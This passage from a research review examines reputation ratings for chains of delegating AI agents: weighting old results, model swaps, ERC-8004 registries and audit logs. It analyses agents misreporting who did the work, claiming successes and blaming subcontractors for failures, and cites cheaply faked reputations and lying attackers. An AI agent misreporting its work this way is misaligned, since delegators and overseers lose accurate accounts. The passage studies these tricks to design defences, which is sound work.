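Tracing successful runs would fix much of this, and it should cost little when the tracer only reads logs. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's model calls for all 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90, or less than a fifth of a cent per run. Their method already labels repairs, so in principle it could credit Charlie with 27 rescues and attribute 30 mistakes to Bob. But they tested it only on failed runs. A successful run has no bad result to work back from, and the tracer would have to recognise a mistake that did no harm.

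## What old results are worth once the downstream agents change

Even if we know exactly who caused each past failure, we still have to predict how b will do next time, because b may use different executors. Methods differ in how much weight they give b's old results. A naive rating counts them in full as evidence about b, whoever did the work. Barakat and colleagues treat them mainly as evidence about the particular chain b used, so results from a different chain count for little. Recency weighting assumes only that newer results are a better guide.

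### Leaving an executor and coming back

Suppose b sends 100 tasks to e, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Then e becomes unavailable, and b sends the next 100 to another executor, h, which succeeds 40 per cent of the time. When e becomes available again, b goes back to it. At that point, b's expected record is 90 + 40 = 130 successes in 200 tasks.

Equal weighting predicts 130/200 = 0.65 for the next task. If results lose half their weight every five tasks, recency weighting predicts 0.40, because e's tasks now have about a millionth of the total weight. With a half-life of 50 tasks, it predicts 0.50. Context weighting excludes h's tasks and predicts 0.90, which is correct as long as e hasn't changed.

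The table also shows how long each method takes to correct itself at average rates if e is as good as before, and if it now succeeds only half the time. The recency method uses a half-life of five tasks.

| Weighting | Forecast when e returns | Tasks to get within 5 points if e is still at 0.9 | Same, if e is now at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.65 | 800 | 400 |
| Recency | 0.40 | 17 | 5 |
| Context | 0.90 | 0 | 700 |
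| Context and recency | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

Context weighting does very badly if e has got worse, because it restores 100 outdated results to full weight. Adding recency weighting solves this, but only once e does a new task. Until then, e's old results are the only relevant ones, so the forecast is 0.90 however old they are. After one new task, the old results have almost no weight. If that task fails, the forecast drops from 0.90 to nearly zero, even though an executor with a 0.9 success rate fails one task in ten. A longer half-life would make the forecast steadier but slower to correct.

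If the delegator can't tell which executor b will use, and both are equally likely, the right forecast is still 0.65.

### A delivery company that switches twice

Barakat and colleagues simulated the same pattern of leaving and returning with their meal delivery company. The company switched to different subcontractors after 100 rounds of one order each, then returned to the original ones after another 100. In each round, they measured the gap between the overall rating each method predicted and the one the customer gave.

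On average over 100 runs, equal weighting did badly after the first switch and less badly after the second, when the ratings from the first 100 rounds became relevant again. Recency weighting adapted better. Context weighting recovered fastest from the first switch and lost no accuracy at the second. Adding recency weighting to it did not improve the results further.

In another version, the subcontractors' own performance changed at round 150. Context weighting still did best between rounds 100 and 150, but then fell behind and got worse at round 200, when it brought back ratings that no longer applied. The combination of context and recency did best.

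These results fit the worked example and support using both kinds of weighting when subcontractors may change in quality. But they can't show whether a record describes the agent or its chain, because the simulation assumes that the company's results depend entirely on the subcontractors at the bottom of the hierarchy. The company has no skill of its own that could carry over after a switch, so equal weighting could get no useful information from the old ratings.

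### When agents switch every few rounds

Miles and Griffiths ran a busier simulation, in which 100 agents provided services to one another for 1,000 rounds. Agents changed subcontractors every 1 to 15 rounds and changed employers just as often. Freak events occurred with a probability of 25 per cent. An agent that wanted a service chose the most trusted provider 80 per cent of the time. Miles and Griffiths measured the total quality and timeliness of the services the agents received, averaged over 50 networks.

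When all three of their mitigating circumstances were present, Miles and Griffiths' method beat FIRE by 10.1 per cent without recency weighting and by 9.3 per cent with it. Recency weighting therefore added nothing once the assessor could look up the circumstances.

The separate tests show much less benefit for delegation chains. When unreliable subcontractors were the only circumstance, the method without recency did significantly worse than FIRE. With recency, it gained only 1.6 per cent. Freak events alone produced a gain of 1.1 per cent, while poor organisational culture alone produced 13.2 per cent without recency. Most of the headline gain therefore seems to come from recognising that people have left badly run organisations, which has little to do with sub-delegation.

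Miles and Griffiths concluded that their subcontractor pattern was imprecise but could not explain why. One possible reason is that it discounts old results without removing them. Suppose a provider does one task per round and is four rounds into using a new subcontractor. The simulation drops records once their recency weight would be 1 per cent or less, which takes about 33 rounds with the five-round half-life Miles and Griffiths used. That leaves 29 older results. If each keeps a weight of 0.25, the value they used for freak events, the four current results have 4 / (4 + 7.25) = 36 per cent of the total weight. FIRE's recency weighting, which doesn't use provenance records, gives those four 43 per cent. Combining it with the 0.25 discount gives them 75 per cent.

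This would also help reconcile the two simulations. Barakat and colleagues gave no weight to results from subcontractors other than the current ones, and each set of subcontractors stayed for 100 rounds, long enough to build a useful record. In Miles and Griffiths' simulation, a typical subcontractor stayed for about eight rounds, so removing the old results would have left an assessor with only a few to go on. Context weighting also had little chance to show its main advantage there, because a memory of 33 rounds would often have lost the earlier results before a provider returned to the same subcontractor.

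### Replacing the model behind an agent

Replacing the model behind an agent doesn't always change the results much. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) loaded the same persona and memories onto three models and tested whether the agent would follow workplace rules under pressure. Across 5,760 runs in several set-ups, the differences depended on which two models were compared.

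With the persona and memories in place, the agent complied 97.1 per cent of the time on Gemma4-31B, 94.5 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 93.8 on GLM-5.3-Flash. Swapping GLM for DeepSeek changed compliance no more than running the same model again. Swapping Gemma for GLM shifted it by 3.3 points, and swapping Gemma for DeepSeek shifted it by 2.5. The evidence for the smaller shift is weak, because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

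Moving from Gemma to GLM more than doubles the rate of violations, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. A delegator would need about 620 tasks on each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Asking the agent wouldn't help, because all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

Scores shift much more when the new model inherits the old one's working history. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of linked tasks, such as buying several products that had to work together, and changed the model partway through. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B outscored the smaller Qwen3.5-4B by nearly 50 points when each worked alone. But when the small model took over with the large model's history, it scored about 35 points higher than it did after handling the earlier tasks itself. Stronger models generally did worse after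 inheriting a weaker model's history.

Some of this happened because later tasks built on earlier purchases, but the pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. The new model also picked up the old one's habits, such as how detailed its searches were and how often it checked its work.

This is a problem for the 0.90 forecast when e returns. If e starts each task afresh, the forecast may be right. If it has to continue from h's notes, it may do worse than its old results suggest, even though its name and model are the same. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues alternated the models in four blocks and scored the last three. The pair completed 23.5 per cent of the shopping tasks when the small Qwen model went first and 45.6 per cent when the large one did, even though the large model handled two of the three scored blocks in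 the first case and only one in the second. Summarising the weaker model's history before the stronger one took over raised the 23.5 per cent to 32.3. A context-weighted rating would therefore need to match both the executor and the history it inherits.

The format of that history also matters. Kang and colleagues cite a test by Goyal and Ray in which memories stored in a fixed format reliably survived a model upgrade, while compressed notes in ordinary language raised or lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced the other.

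A delegator also can't assume that only changes to the lead agent matter. In teams of agents running on GPT-5.4, *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removing agents with keeping them in their roles but switching them to a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B. On a planning task with an orchestrator in charge, the effects of removal were concentrated in a few agents, with an evenness score of 0.58 out of 1. The effects of switching models were spread much more evenly, with a score of 0.93. These scores don't measure the size of the effects, and a different substitute model could give a different pattern.

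An executor's value can also depend on which agent directs it. *BOAD* (2025) selected a team of sub-agents to fix software under one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, then put the same team under Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sub-agents still helped, but less than before. So even a long record of e's work for b may not show exactly how e would perform for c. This is a problem for route-based ratings that give each executor a single success rate.

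### Registries keep the rating when the agent changes

A delegator could discount old results more sensibly if public records showed when an agent changed. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for registries where agents can advertise themselves and receive ratings. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the standard's contracts have been live on the main Ethereum network since January 2026.

An early draft of the standard attaches ratings to a permanent agent number. The owner can change the file that describes the agent, or transfer the number to a new owner, without affecting the agent's past ratings. The draft's function for averaging scores can filter by client and tag, but not by the agent's version. The file has version fields, but in the draft's example they refer to communication protocols, not the model.

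The later format seems to have the same gap. Quicknode's guide *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, updated in May 2026, lists the agent number, client, score, tags, endpoint and optional evidence as parts of each rating, but no separate field for a version. Clients could put the version in a tag, but only if they knew it. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, one commenter objected that the standard is fundamentally a registry for service endpoints, not agents. A delegator may therefore see a rating for an address whose model, subcontractors and owner have all changed since the rating was given.

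Two related proposals would make some changes easier to see. *ERC-8172* (Cyberpaisa) suggests a waiting period before a new address for the agent's description takes effect, because a verified agent can otherwise swap its endpoint or configuration instantly. *ERC-8257* (Sears and Ghods, 2026) proposes a registry of tools in which each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the tool's description, so an edited description would no longer match its hash. Neither proposal would detect a new model behind an unchanged address and description, or reset a rating.

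Mittal's rule, under which a new version cancels the old evidence, would go much further, but it could discourage useful upgrades. In *Tempting the Agent*, an agent that starts again under a new identity loses its rating and the depth of its record. A reset would impose the same loss on an honest agent that improved from 0.8 to 0.9. Its beta rating would return to 0.5 and need about seven tasks to pass a rival rated 0.8, and the agent might not get any tasks.

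A reset would also achieve little where ratings are cheap to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record was enough to fabricate an agent's reputation under ERC-8004, and that this cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on two other networks.

Other proposals avoid a full reset. *AgentReputation* (2026) would give agents separate reputation cards for different contexts. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a rating system in which only new evidence can strengthen an old memory, so a service has to keep earning its reputation. Cairn is closer to recency weighting and doesn't require anyone to announce a change.

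### Detecting a change from the results

Delegators can also check the results themselves for changes. *Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment* (Player and Griffiths, 2018) uses statistical tests to detect when an agent's behaviour has changed, and excludes past results that no longer represent that behaviour. The paper reports that this handles changing agents better than existing methods do. Unlike a fixed half-life, this approach can keep a long record intact while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

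A delegator could extend this idea to e and h by keeping b's results from the two periods separate. When b goes back to e, four successes in a row are about 26 times as likely at a success rate of 0.9 as at 0.4, so the delegator could soon start using the older results again without seeing who did the work. This depends on the two rates being far apart.

Mittal also suggests sending an agent tasks with known answers before trusting it with real ones. With five such tasks, an executor with a success rate of 0.9 gets at least four right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for one with a success rate of 0.4. This test is an easy way to check whether e is still as good as it was, provided e can't tell the test from a real task. The test would be almost useless for detecting a shift as small as the one from Gemma to GLM.

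### An experiment that could separate the agent from its chain

The weight to give old results depends largely on how much the intermediary contributes. If b only forwards tasks, its old results with h are almost no help in predicting how its next task with e will go. If b writes good instructions, checks the work and fixes mistakes, some of its success should carry over to a new executor. Recency weighting is most useful when changes are frequent and hard to see, and when old arrangements rarely come back.

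None of the experiments described here measures this contribution directly. A simple test would pair each of two intermediaries with each of two executors, with the researchers assigning the pairs.

| | With e | With h |
|---|---|---|
| Through b | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Through c | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If b had always used e and c had always used h, their records would show a gap of 50 points. In the full table, 30 of those points come from the executor and 20 from the intermediary. The record therefore describes both the agent and the chain, because b and c perform differently with the same executor and changing executors also affects the results. With 100 tasks in each cell, each of these estimates would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

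The *BOAD* result suggests that the two contributions won't always simply add, so a serious version would need more agents and enough tasks to measure how well particular pairs work together. For AI agents, it should also include some runs in which the executor inherits another agent's history and some in which it starts with none.

Assigning the executors would not test how well an intermediary chooses them. A second stage should therefore let each intermediary pick its own replacement, then compare how well equal, recency and context weighting predict the results. If ratings earned with old executors helped predict success with newly chosen ones, a delegator would have good reason to keep them. This stage would need many replacements as well as many tasks. b's 200 results are plenty for estimating how good e and h are, but they include only two choices of executor, and b may have been forced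 into one of those when e became unavailable.

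## How much of the chain the delegator can see, and whether agents report it truthfully

Researchers who assign the executors know who did each task, but a delegator usually has to rely on what the intermediary tells it, and the intermediary may prefer not to disclose this. Recency weighting and statistical tests for change avoid this problem because they use only results and dates. The other corrections to the naive rating need information that intermediaries hold.

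| Method | What the delegator must know | What it can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by position | Every agent in the past chain, in order | Rate only the direct delegatee |
| Route-based values | The delegation graph and each executor's results | Compare direct delegatees with an ordinary bandit rule |
| DIG | Its neighbours' rewards for executing and delegating | Estimate its chances from past results |
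| Context weighting | Who did each part of past tasks, and who will do the next one | Weight results equally or by age |
| Failure tracing | The messages and tool calls behind the result | Hold the direct delegatee responsible |

Route-based values require the most information about the chain, and Oren concedes that real agents may know only part of the graph and only some of the agents that handled a task. GraphHarness, the system by Cheng and colleagues, needs only short summaries from neighbouring agents, but an agent could falsify those too.

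### Seeing only the direct subcontractors

Barakat and colleagues measured the harm from limited visibility with their simulated meal delivery company, which switched subcontractors after 100 orders and later returned to the original ones. The food supplier stayed the same, but the courier and the supplier's own cook, packaging maker and packer all changed.

With no visibility, context weighting was the same as equal weighting and did badly after each switch. With only the courier and the supplier visible, it recovered part of the accuracy it had with full visibility. It gave the old orders less weight because the courier had changed, but it couldn't account for the hidden changes of cook and packer.

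The relevance formula shows roughly how much this matters. When the supplier and the courier are the only visible subcontractors, each has a role of 1/2 in delivery time. The supplier matches and the courier doesn't, so an old order has a relevance of 0.5. The table shows how much influence the 100 old orders would still have on the forecast after 20 orders have followed the first switch, ignoring recency.

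| Visibility | Relevance of an old order | Old orders' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0% |
| Direct subcontractors only | 0.5 | 71% |
| None | 1 | 83% |

Seeing the direct subcontractors doesn't help with portion size. Only the supplier counts, so the old orders keep a relevance of 1 even though a new cook is filling the boxes.

Seeing part of the chain helps the delegator only if the changes happen in that part. If Alice knows that Bob uses Charlie but can't see any further, she will notice when Bob drops Charlie, but not when Charlie drops Debbie.

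### Naming the subcontractor only when it helps

An intermediary can also choose what to reveal after it knows the result. Oren points out that a delegatee may want to claim credit for a success without saying who did the work, and to blame its subcontractor for a failure.

Take b's typical record in the six-agent graph, 55 successes and 45 failures from tasks split evenly between d and e. If b claims to have done every successful task itself and names the executor of every failed one, a delegator that believes it would get these beta ratings:

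| Agent | Rating from accurate records | Rating from b's reports |
|---|---|---|
| b, as an executor | 0.50 (no tasks) | 0.98 |
| d | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| e | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The reports make b look almost perfect. They also make e, the best executor in the graph, look as if it always fails, because the only tasks they attribute to e are its 5 failures. Other agents that use these counts to pick an executor would avoid e, even if they never deal with b.

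In this example b lies about its successes. It can also inflate its record by staying silent, because Barakat and colleagues' formula gives an unknown provider a match of 0.5. Suppose b gave its last 100 tasks to h, which completed 40 of them.

- If b still uses h, an honest record gives b a rating of 41/102, or 0.40. If b names h only for the successes, the 60 failures count for half, and b's rating rises to 41/72, or 0.57.
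- If b has just replaced h with an untested executor, none of the old results should count, and b's rating should be 0.50. If b names h only for the failures, they get no weight, but the 40 successes still count for half. b's rating is then 21/22, or 0.95.

Checking b's statements wouldn't expose either trick, because everything b has disclosed is true.

A delegator could remove the incentive by assuming the worst when the executor is hidden, ignoring successes and counting failures in full. But this is very harsh on an intermediary with a legitimate reason to protect its suppliers. If it had 90 successes and 10 failures and named no executors, its rating would be 1/12, or about 0.08.

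It would be fairer to make b decide before each task whether to name the executor, so that it can't hide a result because of how it turned out. It might still hide its worst executors, but the delegator could keep a separate naive rating for tasks with hidden executors and use it to predict the result of the next such task.

### Making honest reports pay

Barakat and colleagues designed their 2021 framework to give providers an incentive to report honestly. After each task, a provider can report the circumstances truthfully, report them falsely or withhold them. The assessor then looks for witnesses. If a provider blames a flood, for example, the witnesses are other providers that were working nearby at the time.

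A report gets a reliability of 0.9 if at least half of the witnesses confirm it and 0.1 if fewer do. Withholding the information gets 0.5. The average reliability of a provider's reports determines how confident the assessor is in the provider's rating. Low confidence pulls the final score towards a newcomer's rating. The table shows the final scores if a newcomer's rating is 0.5 and nothing else reduces confidence.

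| Provider's own rating | Reports confirmed | Reports withheld | Reports contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

A good provider gains from telling the truth, but a poor one scores higher when the assessor doesn't believe it. Barakat and colleagues think this matters less, because clients will still prefer good providers, so poor ones will get little work.

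The test of the framework ran for 2,000 rounds with 50 good providers, 50 less good ones and 100 clients. In each round, a freak event disrupted one of four routes. Providers earned 1 for each job, paid 0.3 for each report they filed, whether true or false, and gradually learned which choices were most profitable.

When clients used FIRE alone, which ignores such reports, providers learned to file nothing. When the assessor discounted results affected by freak events but didn't adjust its confidence, good providers often reported the events that had hurt their results but usually filed nothing on ordinary days. This resembles the selective disclosure that worried Oren, and it suggests that accepting excuses without penalising providers that don't report will encourage it.

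Adding the confidence adjustment led good providers to report truthfully in most cases, whether or not an event had occurred. Less good providers mostly withheld their reports to save the cost.

Barakat and colleagues then added attackers that always reported the opposite of the truth. Honest reporting of ordinary days began to break down once attackers made up more than 20 per cent of providers, but honest reporting of freak events continued until they reached 64 per cent. The threshold is higher for freak events because reporting either kind of day raises confidence, but reporting a freak event also excuses a bad result. More careful attackers told the truth on some routes to keep their reputations and denied real freak events on others to hurt competitors. Against them, honest reporting of freak events broke down at about 30 per cent.

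### Why a handover is harder to check than a flood

The framework also covers sub-delegation, but the simulation included only freak events. A handover may have only two witnesses, where a flood may have dozens, and both have an interest in who gets the credit or blame. If Bob blames Charlie for a bad booking, Charlie has a reason to deny being involved. If Bob takes credit for Charlie's good booking, his report leaves Charlie out and gives the assessor no one to ask.

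The formula treats a report with no handover as missing information, so an honest agent that does all its own work would get a reliability of 0.5. The agent would need a way to declare that it had no subcontractors, and it is hard to see who could confirm that.

The penalty for silence may also be too small. Take the case in which b has just replaced h and names it only for the 60 failures. If h confirms those reports, b's confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Using the 0.5 match for hidden executors, b's final score is

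0.74 × 21/22 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.84.

If b were fully honest, it would score 0.50. The confidence adjustment lowers b's inflated rating from 0.95, but b still gains a lot by being selective. The results on freak events are encouraging, but they don't show that the framework would make intermediaries honest about who did the work.

### Signing before anyone knows the result

Barakat and colleagues had earlier suggested some simpler safeguards:

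- A service's advertisement could list its subcontractors at the time of the task.
- Both sides of a handover could provide or confirm the details.
- The client's contract could require the provider to keep certain records.
- A notary could help ensure that the records are valid.

These methods work best together. An advertisement commits Bob before the result is known, but if it lists five booking agents, Alice still can't tell which one he used. Asking both sides would catch Bob taking credit for Charlie's work only if Charlie files his own record or Alice knows to ask him.

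If Bob and Charlie both sign a receipt when Charlie accepts the task, they record the handover before either knows how the booking will go. Bob can't later hide the handover if the booking succeeds, and Charlie can't deny it if the booking fails. Alice's contract with Bob could require a receipt for every handover, let her withhold payment if one is missing, and bar Bob from making Charlie promise to keep quiet.

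Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that agents register their records in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. The log would issue a receipt for each record. They want a separate service to keep the records because an agent's own account of its behaviour isn't enough to prove anything to a third party.

A log like this can prove that a record existed at a certain time, but not that the set of records is complete. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, or operators that collude across all the roles. If Bob and Charlie have the same owner, they can sign a receipt for a handover that never took place. Such receipts would also help a group that lengthens chains to collect credit.

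### What agent systems record in 2026

The main protocol for passing tasks between AI agents shows the delegator little of the chain. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the goal of letting agents work together without access to each other's internal state. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client gets a task ID, the states the task passes through and a card describing the other agent, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. So if Alice's agent asks Bob's agent for a hotel, the protocol does not require Bob to disclose how his agent handles the request.

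AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, lists the fields in an Agent2Agent (A2A) task in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). They are an ID, a context ID that groups related work, a status, results, a history and a space for extra data. None of these fields is meant for naming a subcontractor. Two agents could put the name in the extra data, but they would first have to agree on a format.

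Alice may occasionally get a hint that other agents are involved. If Charlie's agent lacks a permission it needs, it can pause its task, and Bob's agent can then pause its own task and pass the request back towards Alice. If the agents already have all the permissions they need, Alice won't get this hint.

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes the same gap at the data company Eon. When one agent asked another for a figure, the answer lacked the information needed to check it, and the first agent presented the figure as fact. Schifter's team wrote an extension that sends the database query, the sources and the age of the data along with the answer. The extension would help someone check a result, but it doesn't show which agents did the work.

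#### Identifiers and access tokens

Reliable identifiers would make it harder for an agent to invent or disguise a subcontractor. AGNTCY offers identifiers that other parties can verify, and a signed badge containing the agent's description. But an identifier can also belong to a whole multi-agent system. A valid badge then shows Alice who published the system, but not which of its agents booked her hotel.

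Access tokens come closest to recording a chain. Under OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to accounts and services, a token can contain a nested list of the agents acting for a user. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this list omits the limits each agent placed on the next, and that the server issuing the token writes the list without signed confirmation from the delegating agent. It proposes a new field to fix this. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes optional receipts for earlier handovers. Both proposals are still drafts.

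Even a complete token wouldn't by itself give Alice the information she needs for a rating. Debbie's agent would show it to the hotel's booking service, which could then see that the request began with Alice, but Alice would learn about Debbie only if someone sent the list back or gave her access to a log. An executor that doesn't need access to anyone's account, such as one that only translates a text, may not need a token at all.

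#### Public registries

Registries built on ERC-8004 publish ratings, but they record pairs of agents instead of chains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes a format in which each piece of feedback comes from one client and concerns one agent. An attached file may identify the tool, the A2A task and the payment. If Alice delegates a task to Bob and he subcontracts to Charlie, Bob could rate Charlie, but the format doesn't require anything that would connect this rating to Alice's rating of Bob.

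Few clients supply even the optional details. *AgentValve* reports that more than 98 per cent of the feedback on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base, three blockchain networks, has neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Much of the feedback also seems to come from coordinated groups of accounts:

| Network | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no feedback after removing them |
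|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

ERC-8004 also provides for a third registry where independent validators could record checks of an agent's work. That registry had no confirmed deployment on the networks' main systems by mid-May 2026. Adding a field for subcontractors would help only modestly while so many existing ratings can't be tied to a real task.

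#### Attempts to link the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Existing logs may show what each system did, but they don't consistently show how the request passed between them, so the user can't tell which agent to blame.

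Under their proposal, every handover would produce a delegation record that lists the delegator, the delegatee, what the delegatee may do and until when. All the records from one request would share an ID that links them. These records would provide most of the information about past tasks that context weighting requires, but they wouldn't show who will do the next one. Tracing a failure would also require the message and action records they propose.

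The work is at an early stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, for a meeting to start a working group on the subject. The IETF declined on 6 July 2026, but the proposal is still active as an individual draft, last updated in September. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), another individual draft, concludes that no current standard fully covers the origins of agents in chains with several handovers. BIAN, a banking standards group, has published a separate protocol that would have every action refer back to the original task, so that an auditor could see the full tree of handovers.

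### Reasons to keep the chain private

An intermediary that names the executors it hires may lose clients to them. Suppose a pays b $10 for a task and b pays e $8. Once a knows who e is, it can offer e the $8 directly and save $2. But that $2 may have paid b for finding e and checking its work. If clients routinely bypass intermediaries, few agents will bother to look for good executors, and clients will have to do it themselves.

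Privacy is a concern even when an agent has no need to hide its suppliers. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that audit records can contain personal details, confidential business information and whatever data the agents processed. The shared ID that links the records in a chain also lets outside services connect a user's activities. Even without message content, the linked records can reveal who took part in a job, roughly how big it was and how the agents divided it.

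Reporting also costs money. In their 2021 simulation, Barakat and colleagues assumed that a report used up 30 per cent of the profit on a job, so a provider that reported on every job needed about 43 per cent more jobs to earn as much as one that never reported. At that cost, clients must favour honest providers quite strongly for reporting to pay. The simulation also left out the assessor's cost of comparing reports.

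An honest agent can still have missing records. Schifter notes that independently run agents often disagree about data formats. Her system ignores provenance it can't read and delivers the answer anyway. A rating system that penalised every missing record would therefore penalise some agents for software problems, which small operators might find harder to fix.

A delegator often doesn't need full disclosure. To use context weighting, it needs to know whether the same executor will do the next task, but not the executor's name. A stable pseudonym is enough, so a could see that "executor 7" did the last 50 tasks and will do the next one without being able to hire it directly. Someone other than b would have to issue the pseudonyms, because b could otherwise give d a new one after a run of failures and pretend to have replaced it. With only a pseudonym, a can't apply Oren's route-based rules,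 which require looking up what executor 7 has done for other intermediaries.

For full logs, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a sensitive record and keeping the contents elsewhere. If b registered a hash for every task before it knew the result, it couldn't rewrite those records later. An independent auditor could then ask for a random sample of records, including those of successful tasks, and check that the contents matched the hashes. If b refused to open a record, the auditor could treat that task as a failure.
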